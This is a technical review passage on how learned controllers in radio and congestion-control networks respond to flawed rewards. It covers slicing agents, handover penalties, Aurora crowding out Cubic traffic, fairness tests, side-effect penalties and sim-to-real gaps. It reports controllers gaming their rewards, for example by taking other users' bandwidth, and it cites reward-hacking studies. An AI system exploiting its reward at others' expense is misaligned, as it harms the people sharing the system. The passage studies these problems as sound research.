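In radio networks, *PandORA* (2024), by Tsampazi and colleagues, compares 23 learned agents for O-RAN that differ in their rewards, available actions and how far ahead they look. The agents manage *slices*, shares of a base station's capacity that each serve one type of traffic. The reward is throughput for the broadband slice and packets sent for the slice that serves sensors and similar machines. For the time-critical slice, the reward penalises data waiting in the buffer, because the base station cannot measure end-to-end delay. Tsampazi and colleagues trained the agents on 89 hours of recorded measurements and tested them on Colosseum, a large radio emulator, with one base station and two devices per slice.

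The default reward gives about 72 points per Mbps of broadband and 0.229 per sensor packet, and subtracts 0.00005 per buffered byte. An alternative reward raises the weight per sensor packet to 1.5. Agents could control slicing (how much capacity each slice gets), scheduling (how a slice divides its capacity among its users), or both. The table gives median results for agents trained with PPO.

| Weights | Agent controls | Discount factor | Broadband (Mbps) | Sensor packets |
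|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Slicing and scheduling | 0.5 | 4.168 | 16 |
| Default | Slicing | 0.5 | 4.114 | 26 |
| Default | Slicing | 0.99 | 3.636 | 37 |
| Default | Scheduling | 0.99 | 2.125 | 25 |
| Higher sensor weight | Slicing and scheduling | 0.5 | 4.208 | 21 |

Raising the sensor weight more than sixfold increased sensor packets from 16 to 21 without reducing throughput. Taking scheduling away from the agent, with the weights unchanged, increased them to 26 but reduced throughput by 1.3 per cent. Under the default weights, ten packets add 2.3 points to the reward, the same as 0.03 Mbps of throughput, so the agent with both controls earned a higher reward by giving up ten packets for an extra 0.054 Mbps. As in the traffic simulator, more freedom of action seems to have helped the agent to pursue what added most to its reward.

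The reward does not explain all of these results. The agent that sent the most sensor packets, 37, scored worse by its own weights than the one that sent 26, because it lost 34 points for throughput and gained 2.5 for packets. When Tsampazi and colleagues shortened the interval between measurements and actions from 250 to 100 milliseconds for an agent that controlled only scheduling, its throughput rose from 2.02 to 4.028 Mbps and it sent two fewer packets. *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), an earlier study of 12 agents, had concluded that slices with similar goals compete and that suitable weights can reduce the competition. The later measurements support this, but some other design choices had larger effects than the weights.

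The time-critical slice shows how a penalty can be almost absent from the reward without anyone noticing. The largest buffer in the records, 20,186 bytes, would lower an agent's reward by about one point, as much as losing 0.014 Mbps of broadband. Yet the median buffer was empty in every test at the location that supplied the training data. At a new location, with moving devices and heavier traffic, an agent that controlled both slicing and scheduling left a median of 52 bytes waiting. That small backlog would have lowered the reward by only 0.003 points. Tests under light traffic cannot show whether such a low weight would protect the slice in real congestion.

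### What a switch costs

*Handoff Design in User-Centric Cell-Free Massive MIMO Networks Using DRL* (2025) treats handovers as lost time in networks where several access points serve each phone together. Its reward multiplies the data rate by the fraction of each step that remains after handovers. Any change incurs a fixed overhead, and each access point added or removed incurs more. For example, if the fixed overhead takes 5 per cent of a step and each access point added or removed takes another 3 per cent, two changes leave 89 per cent of the step for data. If those changes would raise the rate from 100 to 110 Mbps, a reward without the overhead would favour the switch, even though the phone would get only 110 × 0.89, or about 98 Mbps, and should keep its current access points.

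A fixed penalty is easier to write but also easier to get wrong. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Adaptive Handover Protocols* (2025) penalises "ping-pong" handovers, in which a phone soon returns to the station it left. Its reward is the signal quality, plus a bonus *C* for choosing the strongest station, minus the same *C* for a ping-pong. If a phone returns to the strongest station, the bonus and penalty cancel, and the agent is still rewarded for the better signal. At that step, the reward therefore favours the behaviour the penalty is meant to discourage. Link-failure penalties and the time each handover takes may change this over a longer run.

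Other designs assume the size of the cost. *xApp Empowered Resource Management for Non-Terrestrial Users in 5G O-RAN Networks* gives handovers and outages equal weight, with the stated aim of avoiding the complications of tuning. *Topology-Aware Handover Management for Service Continuity in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) penalises the delay of each handover and short gaps between handovers, and describes its reward as a surrogate for the switching overhead.

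Leaving out the term does not necessarily cause constant switching. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose handover agent has no such term, extracts readable rules that approximate the agent's decisions. One rule switches the phone only if the new cell's signal exceeds the old one's by 0.12 on the paper's scale and the new cell is not too busy. Conventional handover rules use a similar safety margin. However, another extracted rule permits a switch whenever the old signal is weak and the new one is strong. None of the extracted rules depends on how recently the phone last switched cells.

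Switching a whole cell off and on again takes time. In *Design and Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Saving*, Bordin, Lacava and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could turn seven simulated 5G cells on or off every 100 milliseconds. The radio equipment that the agents switch uses about 65 per cent of a base station's energy. The experiments assume the lightest sleep mode, in which going to sleep and waking take a total of 71 microseconds, a negligible part of the 100-millisecond control step. The deepest mode takes at least a second, or ten control steps, so an agent trained for the lightest mode could badly misjudge the deepest one.

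The reward balances throughput against energy use, lost connections and a switching penalty. The penalty is 0.9 for a cell that has been active for only 100 milliseconds, 0.35 after one second, and almost nothing after ten. It discourages rapid switching, but its values were chosen, not measured from the time or energy that waking a cell takes. The energy term multiplies the number of data units a cell sends by its transmit power. It therefore leaves out the energy used for waking, and a cell appears to save energy simply because it carries less traffic.

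Bordin and colleagues compared six agents with a baseline that kept every cell on. The agent that saved the most energy used 24.2 per cent less but delivered 52.3 per cent less throughput. Another agent, with the same reward weights but a different training algorithm, lost less than 23.5 per cent of throughput. Modest changes in the weights also affected the results. With weights of 0.51 for throughput and 0.19 for energy, one agent saved about 5.5 per cent of energy and lost 20 per cent of throughput, by the reported margins. With weights of 0.45 and 0.20, and slightly more weight on lost connections, another saved 13.6 per cent of energy and lost 34 per cent of throughput.

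All six rewards include the switching cost, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is omitted. *Enabling Deep Reinforcement Learning Research for Energy Saving in Open RAN* (2026) presents an open training environment for the same task, with the cost of activating a cell as one weighted part of the reward. A researcher could easily test the omission there by training one agent with that weight set to zero and another with it restored, then counting every activation's cost when evaluating both.

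### Penalties against limits

If results are this sensitive to the reward weights, an operator might prefer to state a critical requirement as a limit, as in the constrained decision processes described earlier. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) tested this idea on a simulated base station that divides its capacity among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. The agents had to use little bandwidth while keeping the gaming users' average latency within a limit.

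The *penalty agent* has a single reward, half for saving bandwidth and half for a latency score that drops steeply near the limit. *Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing* (2023) used the same kind of reward to keep latency reasonable. The *constrained agent* is rewarded only for saving bandwidth and treats latency as a separate cost, whose weight it adjusts as it learns. SafeSlice keeps the penalty agent's reward and adds a filter. A prediction model estimates the latency of each allocation before it takes effect. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the filter substitutes the closest allocation with a predicted latency within the limit.

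Nagib and colleagues trained all three agents with a latency limit of 10 milliseconds, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar traffic, with either the same limit or a new one of 5 milliseconds. The agents continued to learn during the tests. The penalty agent exceeded the long-run limit in all four combinations. The constrained agent kept violations low only when conditions resembled its training. SafeSlice met the long-run limit in every combination and had the fewest momentary violations, up to 93.24 per cent fewer than the other agents. It used slightly less bandwidth than the constrained agent but more than the penalty agent.

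The 93.24 per cent is a relative reduction, and *SafeSlice* gives no absolute violation rates in its text. If the comparison agent broke the limit in 50 per cent of steps, SafeSlice would still break it in about 3.4 per cent. If the comparison agent broke it in 10 per cent, SafeSlice would break it in about 0.7 per cent. An operator whose contract allows one violation in 1,000 would reject both rates.

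The experiment also does not isolate the difference between penalties and limits, because the constrained agent uses a different learning algorithm from the other two and SafeSlice itself contains a penalty. All the penalty results come from equal weights on bandwidth and latency, so they do not rule out that a heavier latency penalty would work. The experiment best supports checking each action before it takes effect. The constrained agent could not adapt quickly when the traffic or the limit changed, whereas the filter can apply a new limit at once, without retraining.

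But the filter depends on accurate predictions. Their typical error was 4.42 milliseconds, which is tolerable with a limit of 10 but almost as large as a limit of 5, and SafeSlice did worse when the limit was tightened. The published procedure also doesn't specify what to do in an overload when the model predicts that every allocation will break the limit. The limit applies to average latency, so it doesn't protect each user. If three players have latencies of 3, 3 and 21 milliseconds, the average is 9, which passes a limit of 10 although one player's game may be unusable.

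### When nobody knows the true reward

Every comparison with a true reward depends on which reward the experimenter chose as the true one. In the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues took the patient's total expenses as the true objective and health risk as the flawed proxy. Their larger controllers reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true objective and the cost of insulin as the flawed proxy. A controller that hacks its reward in one paper might therefore count as a success in the other. Network operators face similar choices. *PandORA* does not say whether 11 more sensor packets justify losing 0.48 Mbps of broadband, and operators cannot settle that by experiment.

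Knowing the true reward also improves the remedies' reported results, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. An operator who cannot measure that reward would have to choose the strength some other way, and might choose badly.

Pan and colleagues tested whether a flawed controller can be detected without the true reward. Their detectors compare its actions with those of a trusted controller and flag large differences. They measured success as the chance that a detector scores a harmful controller higher than an acceptable one, so guessing would achieve 50 per cent. On the 23 controllers trained on average speed in the merging scenario, seven of them harmful, three detectors achieved 52.7, 55.4 and 71.4 per cent. The third detector reached 88.1 per cent in the epidemic simulator but only 57.1 per cent on another proxy reward in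 the merging scenario. An operator could use the conventional controller already in service as the trusted one. But such a detector measures only how differently the new controller acts, and a controller that improves on the old one will also act differently.

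## Experiments on harm to other network users

Senders that share a link also share its queue, so each packet one sender adds delays the packets behind it, including those from other senders. A learned sender's reward usually counts only the delay to its own packets. Harm to competing traffic is therefore the clearest case of a side effect in networks, and experimenters can measure it by adding a second sender to the link.

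### How Aurora's reward favours crowding out

Under its reward of 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, Aurora can raise its reward by crowding out another sender. Suppose Aurora shares the earlier link of 300 packets per second equally with a Cubic sender. With no queue, latency is 0.1 seconds and Aurora's reward is 1,500 − 100 = 1,400. Aurora then speeds up and fills the link's 30-packet buffer, which adds 0.1 seconds of latency, and both senders start losing packets. Cubic cuts its rate by 30 per cent, to 105 packets per second, and Aurora takes the 45 that Cubic gave up.

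The two rates again add up to 300, so the queue stays full but the link stops dropping packets. Aurora's reward is now 1,950 − 200 = 1,750. It has gained 450 points for throughput and lost 100 for latency. Losing 5 per cent of its packets would have reduced the reward by another 100 points per interval, but only until Cubic backed off. The Cubic user has lost 30 per cent of their throughput and has twice the latency, and Aurora's reward includes neither of these harms.

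Cubic will speed up again, and both senders will lose packets again. Cubic will probably be the one to slow down, because Aurora's training links drop up to 5 per cent of packets at random, whatever the sender does, so Aurora learns to tolerate some loss. Jay and colleagues present this tolerance as a strength. On a link with 1 per cent random loss, Aurora often sped up after a loss and used far more of the capacity than Cubic did. They also say that they did not optimise for all senders jointly or analyse where competing senders would settle.

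A sender trained alongside other traffic can still be rewarded for taking that traffic's share of the link. *MARLIN* (Galliera, Morelli and colleagues, 2023) trained a sender on a real network whose router limited traffic to 250 kilobytes per second, while another machine sent background traffic over the same link. The basic reward is −*target*/(*target* + *delivered*), where the target is the amount of data that would have used the link fully. If the target is based on the whole 250 kilobytes per second, it is 2,500 kilobytes after ten seconds. A sender that has delivered half of this scores −0.67, and one that has delivered all of it, leaving nothing for anyone else, gets a higher score of −0.5. A second version of the reward penalises increases in the sender's own RTT. Galliera and colleagues state that fairness to other traffic was not one of their objectives.

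### Three ways to measure the harm

*Goodput* is the rate at which useful data reaches the receiving application, so it excludes retransmissions. When two senders run the same controller, the *goodput ratio* is the smaller goodput divided by the larger. A ratio of 1 means equal shares, and 0.5 means one sender gets twice as much. In tests against Cubic, experimenters instead divide the tested sender's goodput by Cubic's, so a ratio above 1 means the tested sender took more.

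Jain's index handles any number of senders. For *N* senders with throughputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

(Σ*x*ᵢ)² / (*N* Σ*x*ᵢ²)

which is 1 for equal shares and 1/*N* if one sender gets everything. The index can make unequal shares look mild. If two senders get 10 and 5 Mbps, it is 225/250 = 0.9.

Neither measure shows what throughput the other user would have had without the learned sender. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a student course report, measured this in a simplified copy of Aurora's simulator. When they shared a link, Aurora averaged 3.03 Mbps and Cubic 0.32, a ratio of 9.5. Yet Cubic's throughput was on average only 24 per cent lower than when it had the link to itself. Cubic evidently used little of the capacity even when alone, probably because the simulated links drop packets at random and Cubic treats these losses as congestion. Much of the capacity Aurora took would therefore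 have gone unused without it.

This comparison fits the definition of a side effect better than the ratio does, but it also counts fair sharing as harm. If Cubic could fill a link by itself and a competitor took exactly half, the comparison would show a 50 per cent loss for Cubic. Experimenters need both measures to tell whether a competitor is using idle capacity or taking it from other users.

### Six thousand flows over an emulated link

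Giacomoni and Parisis (2024) conducted the first systematic study of reinforcement learning congestion controllers in emulation, *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control*. None of the reinforcement learning schemes available to them included fairness in its reward. Aurora did poorly, particularly when several flows (connections, each with one sender) competed. Mazilu and colleagues, including Giacomoni and Parisis, then repeated and expanded the study, but left Aurora out to keep their plots legible.

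The enlarged study ran for 404 hours and analysed 6,270 flows. It tested three controllers trained by reinforcement learning (Orca, Sage and Astraea), along with Cubic, BBRv3 and Vivace. Vivace continually tries small changes to its sending rate and keeps those that help. Most tests used a *dumbbell* topology, in which a single bottleneck link separates all the senders from all the receivers. The first fairness test used a 100 Mbps link, RTTs from 20 to 200 milliseconds, and buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 times the BDP. With an RTT of 80 milliseconds, the BDP is 1 megabyte, so the largest buffer holds 4 megabytes and adds 320 milliseconds of delay when full.

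Mazilu and colleagues ran one flow for 2,000 RTTs and added a second a quarter of the way through. They compared the two flows' goodputs only over the last 500 RTTs, to give the flows time to settle. They ran each experiment five times.

Two Orca flows shared bandwidth unfairly in an ordinary setting, with a buffer of one BDP. The goodput ratio between them was consistently below 0.5, so one flow got more than twice as much as the other. Two plain Cubic flows shared substantially better under the same conditions. Orca combines Cubic, which adjusts the congestion window at every acknowledgement, with a neural network that resets the window at longer intervals. Its designers expected the Cubic part and a term in the reward to make it fair. Orca improved with the smaller and larger buffers, but it was fairer than Cubic only with the largest buffer, and only at some RTTs. These results match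 those of Giacomoni and Parisis, except that they found Orca less fair with the smallest buffer.

Conventional controllers also shared unfairly in some conditions. With a buffer of four BDPs, two Cubic flows lose packets so rarely that they take a long time to reach equal shares. In the same setting, the second BBRv3 flow sometimes left its start-up phase too early and settled on too low an estimate of the link's capacity, depending on when it started relative to the first flow's probing. Cubic is also unfair between flows with different RTTs, especially with a small buffer. With a buffer of one BDP, a BBRv3 flow with a long RTT starved one with an RTT of 20 milliseconds. Orca's failure at one BDP is more significant, because both conventional controllers shared well there between flows with equal RTTs.

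A fair split can be unequal when one flow crosses more links than the others. In another test, a long flow crossed three 100 Mbps links in a row, each also carrying a local flow. Maximizing the summed logarithmic utility used earlier for two senders would give the long flow 25 Mbps and each local flow 75 Mbps, because every megabit for the long flow takes one from each of the three local flows. Cubic and BBRv3 came close to this split, as did Astraea within its training range, although Astraea had trained only on single bottlenecks. With the two smaller buffers, Orca's long flow got less than 25 Mbps, while Sage's sometimes got more than the local flows when RTTs were short.

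### Competing with Cubic

A controller that shares well with copies of itself may still harm users of older software. Mazilu and colleagues call a controller friendly if it takes no more than Cubic does, even when the split is unequal. The table describes their tests of one flow joining a Cubic flow that was already running.

| Controller | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
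| Orca | Dominates Cubic | Friendlier | Usually gets less than Cubic |
| Sage | Often takes more, with wide variation | Yields most of the link | Yields most of the link |
| Astraea | Friendly at most RTTs | Yields, almost completely above 140 ms | Yields, almost completely above 60 ms |
| BBRv3 | Dominates Cubic | Dominates Cubic | Fairer at long RTTs |

Some results depended on which flow started first. With an RTT of 100 milliseconds and a buffer of one BDP, Orca shared the link fairly when Cubic started first but dominated when Orca started first. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to Orca's reliance on the lowest RTT and highest throughput it has seen. If Cubic is already filling the link, Orca never observes the true value of either, so it competes less aggressively. A friendliness test that always started Cubic first would not have revealed the harm.

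The number of competitors also mattered. With the smallest buffer and several Cubic flows running, an Orca flow got close to 100 times the average Cubic flow's goodput, and an Astraea flow got at least ten times the average. Sage took more as more Cubic flows joined. Mazilu and colleagues conjecture that it had learned from recordings with too few Cubic competitors and responded to more competition by sending more aggressively. BBRv3, a conventional controller already in wide use, took two to three times the average Cubic flow's goodput with the two smaller buffers and more with the largest. A rule that no new controller may take more than Cubic would therefore exclude BBRv3 too.

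In Astraea's results with larger buffers, the harm falls on its own user rather than on others. Its reward penalises latency, so it slows down when Cubic fills the buffer, and Cubic takes the bandwidth it gives up. The same penalty that keeps Astraea from crowding out other traffic leaves its own user with almost no bandwidth. Someone downloading a file over Astraea would probably consider this reward misspecified, even though other users would have no reason to object.

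### Training senders together

In *Astraea*, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier learned controllers shared links poorly because their training optimised a single flow. They say fairness is hard to add because a flow trained alone has no competitors to share with, and because no single measurement captures fairness. They therefore train several learners together on a shared link and include fairness in the reward. Once deployed, each sender acts on its own measurements.

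The remedy worked in networks that resembled those used in training. Mazilu and colleagues found that two Astraea flows shared bandwidth well at RTTs between 10 and 140 milliseconds, the range used in training. Fairness declined when both flows had RTTs of 160 to 200 milliseconds, but they still shared almost equally when one was in that range and the other had an RTT of 20 milliseconds. Fairness also varied with capacity and was highest between 40 and 100 Mbps, the range used in training. In a harder test, four flows with RTTs of 200 milliseconds joined one after another. They settled quickly, but on very unequal shares, and the first flow kept most of its advantage.

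The test set-up may explain some of Astraea's good original results. Mazilu and colleagues found that the published code configured the emulated links for *fair queueing*, in which the link gives each flow its own queue and serves the queues in turn. This evens out the flows' shares of the link even if one sender is greedy. Mazilu and colleagues cannot be certain that the original experiments used this configuration. Without fair queueing, they found Astraea very good within its range but not exceptional.

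Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury*, explain why fairness is hard to carry over to new networks. When two senders see the same delay, the one sending faster should back off more, so each needs some information about its own throughput. But Astraea was trained on links of up to 100 Mbps, so its throughput measurements on a 350 Mbps link were unlike any in its training, and three Astraea flows shared that link poorly. When Tian and colleagues removed the throughput measurements and retrained Astraea, it could hardly learn to settle even on the training links.

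A simpler penalty for taking too much bandwidth can backfire. Mbrice and Liu reduced Aurora's reward whenever the sender exceeded its estimated fair share, then ran it against an unmodified Aurora. At the best penalty strength, Jain's fairness index was 0.876. At two and a half times that strength, it fell to 0.638, and the penalized sender got 3.1 Mbps while its competitor got 0.4 Mbps. The penalized sender started alone on the link in these tests, and Mbrice and Liu suggest that it learned to claim capacity early and keep it.

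Two unmodified Auroras scored 0.901, higher than any modified version. Against Cubic, the best penalty widened the gap from a factor of 9.5 to 13, while quadrupling the weight on packet loss narrowed it to 5.2. Each setting was trained only once, in a very simple simulator, so the results are weak evidence about real networks. Still, they show that a penalty tuned against one kind of competitor may increase the harm to another.

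### Correcting the rate after the decision

Jury, the controller that Tian and colleagues propose, takes the job of fairness away from the neural network. The network sees only changes in RTT and loss, which should be the same for everyone at a bottleneck. It outputs a range of possible actions with midpoint μ and radius δ. A fixed formula then picks a point in the range according to *s*, the sender's estimated share of the link:

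action = μ + (1 − 2*s*)δ

The sender estimates *s* by changing its rate and measuring the effect on its throughput. Suppose two senders fill a 100 Mbps link at 80 and 20 Mbps. If the larger sender raises its rate by 10 per cent, it sends 88 of the 108 Mbps arriving at the link, and its throughput rises by only 1.9 per cent. If the smaller sender raises its rate by 10 per cent instead, it sends 22 of 102 Mbps, and its throughput rises by 7.8 per cent. The senders can calculate their shares, 0.8 and 0.2, from these increases. With μ = 0 and δ = 1, the actions are −0.6 and +0.6, so the larger sender shrinks its congestion window by about 1.5 per cent and the smaller enlarges its own by the same percentage, and these corrections continue until the shares are equal.

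The estimate assumes that the link is full and that the other senders hold their rates steady during the measurement. Real measurements are noisy, so Jury averages several of them.

Tian and colleagues ran three Jury flows together 60 times, on links of 20 to 400 Mbps, and reported an average Jain's fairness index of 0.94. Only one run in 20 scored below 0.82. Five flows with RTTs from 70 to 210 milliseconds also shared a link almost equally. Jury was trained only on links of 20 to 100 Mbps with RTTs of 10 to 60 milliseconds, so these results support the claim that its fairness carries over to conditions outside its training. But Tian and colleagues designed Jury themselves, and Mazilu and colleagues, who list its code as unreleased, did not test it.

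The same experiments gave Orca an average index of 0.91. A goodput ratio of 0.5 between two flows is an index of 0.9, which explains most of the apparent conflict with Orca's ratios of below 0.5. Tian and colleagues also retrained Orca alongside two to ten competing flows, whereas Mazilu and colleagues used the model its designers had released. Even Jury's index of 0.94 is equivalent to one of three flows getting about 1.65 times as much as each of the others, though some of that inequality may come from the time newcomers need to catch up.

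Jury's guarantee extends only to other Jury flows, because Cubic does not apply the correction. Jury took less bandwidth than Cubic in tests with a buffer of one BDP, but Tian and colleagues say that this is not guaranteed in other settings. They also question whether it should be, because Cubic uses lossy links poorly and a controller that never took more than Cubic would waste the same capacity.

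### Penalising side effects in general

These remedies all name the harm in advance. *Attainable utility preservation* tries to avoid side effects that the designer has not thought of. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent one or more auxiliary rewards, which need have nothing to do with its task. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the best return that the agent could still earn under auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent then trains on

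*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × average over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

where *R* is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase, for example, removes the option of doing anything that needs a vase, so it should change some auxiliary values even if no reward mentions vases.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which an agent moves through a grid of living cells and can destroy patterns without affecting its reward. With a single auxiliary reward, learned from random exploration, the agent caused about 28 to 75 per cent of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused, depending on the task. In the task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39 per cent of the ordinary agent's side effects and earned 11 per cent more reward. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

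Differences between congestion control and SafeLife may make this penalty ineffective. For Aurora, doing nothing most naturally means keeping the current rate. A sender that already fills nine-tenths of a link when a newcomer arrives would incur no penalty for keeping its rate and might incur one for slowing down. The method also penalises easily reversible actions only lightly, so it might do little to deter a sender from causing a queue that disrupts a video call but drains within seconds. Engineers could measure each action against sending nothing, much as Mbrice and Liu measure harm, but the penalty might then discourage the sender from using even an idle link.

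### Reactions outside the model

Other people may also respond to a controller in ways its designers did not model. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, calls this *exogenous feedback*. A learning thermostat, for instance, may lead the people in a house to dress differently, which changes the temperatures they ask it to maintain. A simulator can include Cubic's response to packet loss, which takes less than a second, but a company's response to months of slow downloads is much harder to include. If the company's engineers see BBRv3 flows getting two to three times as much bandwidth as their Cubic flows, they may switch to BBRv3, and a controller trained to share with Cubic will then face different competitors. Experiments lasting a few minutes cannot reveal such changes. CHAI recommends that designers keep a running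 record of how the controller and its surroundings change after deployment.

Separately trained O-RAN applications in a mobile network can be part of each other's environment. Suppose one application switches off a quiet cell to save energy, and the cell's phones move to a neighbouring cell. A second application, which divides the neighbouring cell's capacity among slices, was never trained on so much traffic and protects broadband by taking capacity from sensors. The first application's reward rises because energy use falls, while the second's hardly changes because sensor packets count for little in it. To measure this conflict, engineers could run each application alone and then both together on the same traffic, and compare the service each group of users receives.

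## Comparisons of the same controller in simulation, emulation and hardware

Most of the harms described so far appeared in simulators or emulators. An operator wants to know whether these controllers would behave the same way on real equipment. Researchers can test this by running one controller in two environments, but if its scores differ, they cannot tell why from the scores alone.

### Four places for a mismatch

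*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) divides the sim-to-real gap by the parts of a control step. The network is in a state *s*, but the controller sees only an observation, *h*(*s*). The controller requests an action *a*, and the network carries out *g*(*a*), which may differ from the request. A simulator can be wrong about *h*, *g*, the transition model or the reward.

For example, a simulator may give an O-RAN application the exact amount of data waiting at a base station, while a real base station reports only an average over the last few moments. This is an *observation gap*. There is an *action gap* if a simulated cell wakes as soon as the controller orders it to, while real equipment in its deepest sleep needs a second. There is a *transition gap* if a real sender takes longer than a simulated one to detect lost packets, so that the same action leads to a different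 next state. A *reward gap* arises when the simulator cannot compute something that matters to the operator, such as the energy used to wake the cell.

The reward gap largely overlaps with misspecified rewards and omitted costs. The other gaps also overlap. For example, if a controller takes five milliseconds to compute a sending rate, the queue will have changed by the time the rate takes effect. Engineers can call this either a late action or an outdated observation.

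### Adding the missing software

Valentine and colleagues ran six congestion controllers in the OMNeT++ simulator and on Linux networking software in the Mininet emulator. The six were Cubic, two versions of BBR, the partly learned controller Orca, and two controllers designed for satellite links. Their most informative experiment used BBRv3, which is not learned. Its rules are essentially the same in both environments, so differences in its behaviour come mainly from the surrounding software.

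Valentine and colleagues ran a single BBRv3 flow over a 100 Mbps link with an RTT of 50 milliseconds and a buffer of one BDP. They doubled the link's capacity for 15 seconds, later doubled the RTT for 25 seconds, and finally dropped 1 per cent of packets at random for 15 seconds. They ran this schedule on Linux and in three versions of the simulator, each with one more mechanism than the last.

The most basic version had only selective acknowledgement, which lets a receiver report exactly which packets have arrived. It lacked pacing, so BBRv3 could not spread its packets out at the rate it had estimated. In an extreme case, a sender might release a whole BDP, here 625 kilobytes, in one burst. If the burst arrived at 1 Gbps, the link would forward only about 62 kilobytes during the five milliseconds it took to arrive. The rest would form a queue that delayed the next packet by 45 milliseconds.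 A paced sender could transmit the same amount over 50 milliseconds and cause almost no queue.

Adding pacing brought the simulation closer to Linux until packets were lost. Linux detects losses using RACK, which relies partly on elapsed time. Without RACK, the simulated sender relied more on acknowledgements for later packets, so it began recovering at different moments, resent different packets, and took a different amount of time to restore its estimate of the link's capacity. Adding RACK brought its congestion window closer to the one on Linux, but the two still didn't match exactly. Valentine and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to details such as the timing of acknowledgements and the integer arithmetic in Linux's version of BBR.

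A learned controller trained in the basic simulator would have faced the same errors. Its reward would have reflected bursts that Linux smooths out and loss recovery that Linux handles differently, so training could have favoured actions that suit the simulator's faults. The experiment does not test this directly, because BBRv3 does not learn.

### Where the two versions of Orca agreed

With the missing mechanisms in place, Valentine and colleagues ran a 300-second test in which the link's capacity and RTT changed every 15 seconds. They repeated it 50 times, with and without random loss. The simulated results largely matched the emulated ones. Orca responded poorly to the changes in both environments, which Valentine and colleagues attribute mainly to the measurements and reward it uses.

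Two Orca flows sharing a 100 Mbps link with an RTT of 20 milliseconds and a buffer of five BDPs also had similar total goodput and average delay in simulation and emulation. But the simulated flows shared the link much more fairly than the emulated ones, particularly when their RTTs differed. The other controllers showed broadly similar fairness in both environments. An engineer who checked only Orca's total goodput would miss that the simulator overstated its fairness.

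Valentine and colleagues think the disagreement probably arose because they had to retrain Orca for the simulator with a different learning algorithm, so the two environments ran different policies. The simulator itself may therefore not be the cause. They also note that neither Orca's measurements nor its reward explicitly includes fairness. Two training runs could therefore reach similar efficiency, which the reward does measure, and still divide a link's capacity differently.

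Using the same algorithm might not have solved the problem, because even with fixed random seeds, small numerical differences between processors or software versions can build up during training and produce a different controller. To measure the effect of the environment alone, researchers have to train a policy once, freeze it and run it in both environments.

### A clock that stops while the controller thinks

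Event-driven simulators stop their clock while the controller computes. If a sender measures its queue at 10 seconds and takes five milliseconds to choose a new rate, the simulator applies that rate at 10 seconds, when the queue is still as measured. On a real machine, the rate takes effect at 10.005 seconds, and packets have kept arriving in the meantime.

The delay matters during training as well as testing. Valentine and colleagues explain that it is always present on a real stack and shapes the policy the controller learns. A five-millisecond lag may do little damage on an internet path with an RTT of 50 milliseconds. In a data centre, where the RTT is around 10 microseconds, the same lag would last 500 round trips.

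### From a neural network to a network card

Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, encountered this problem when they moved a controller called RL-CC out of its simulator. It runs on network interface cards, which connect servers to a data centre's network, and a separate copy controls each flow. Each copy uses only its own flow's sending rate, RTT and past decisions. It acts by multiplying the rate by a number, and its reward is

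−(*target* − max(*inflation* − β, 0) × √*rate*)²

where *inflation* is the current RTT divided by the RTT of an empty network, and engineers choose *target* and β. Flows with similar paths through the same bottleneck see about the same inflation. Once inflation exceeds β, only one rate earns the maximum reward of zero, and that rate is the same for all of them. The reward therefore favours equal shares, unlike Aurora's.

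The original neural network had 2,753 parameters, too many for the card's programmable processor, which also lacks floating-point arithmetic. Fuhrer and colleagues built smaller networks that used whole numbers, but each decision still took 450 microseconds. Replacing the network's internal memory with a short list of recent measurements cut this to 17 microseconds, but their limit was about 2 microseconds.

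They met it through *distillation*, in which a simpler model learns to imitate a trained one. They recorded what the trained network observed and did, then fitted up to ten small decision trees to reproduce its actions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no comparisons, which the card can run very quickly. Each decision then took 0.9 microseconds.

In simulation, the trees matched the 17-microsecond network almost exactly. With 64 flows sending to one receiver, both had a goodput of 0.92 of link capacity and latencies of about 12 microseconds. The simulation used a decision time of 2 microseconds for both. Fuhrer and colleagues then tested all three versions on seven real cards connected to one switch. The table gives goodput as a fraction of link capacity and the average number of packets dropped per flow.

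| Version | Decision time (µs) | Goodput, 16 flows | Goodput, 64 flows | Goodput, 128 flows | Drops, 64 flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with memory | 450 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 60,000 |
| Network without memory | 17 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 60,000 |
| Decision trees | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.59 |

The two controllers were indistinguishable in simulation but differed by a factor of almost three on hardware. At 100 Gbps, a sender can transmit about 210 kilobytes before its next rate takes effect if the delay is 17 microseconds, but only about 11 kilobytes if it is 0.9 microseconds. With only 16 flows, however, both neural networks did slightly better than the trees, so an engineer who tested the cards only under light load would have chosen the wrong version.

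Fuhrer and colleagues attribute the collapse to slow decisions. The conversion to whole numbers could also have harmed the networks, although their good results with 16 flows make this less likely. The two networks did about equally badly even though one took 26 times as long to decide, which suggests that the damage does not grow steadily with the delay. Repeating the test in the simulator with a 17-microsecond delay would show whether the delay alone explains the collapse.

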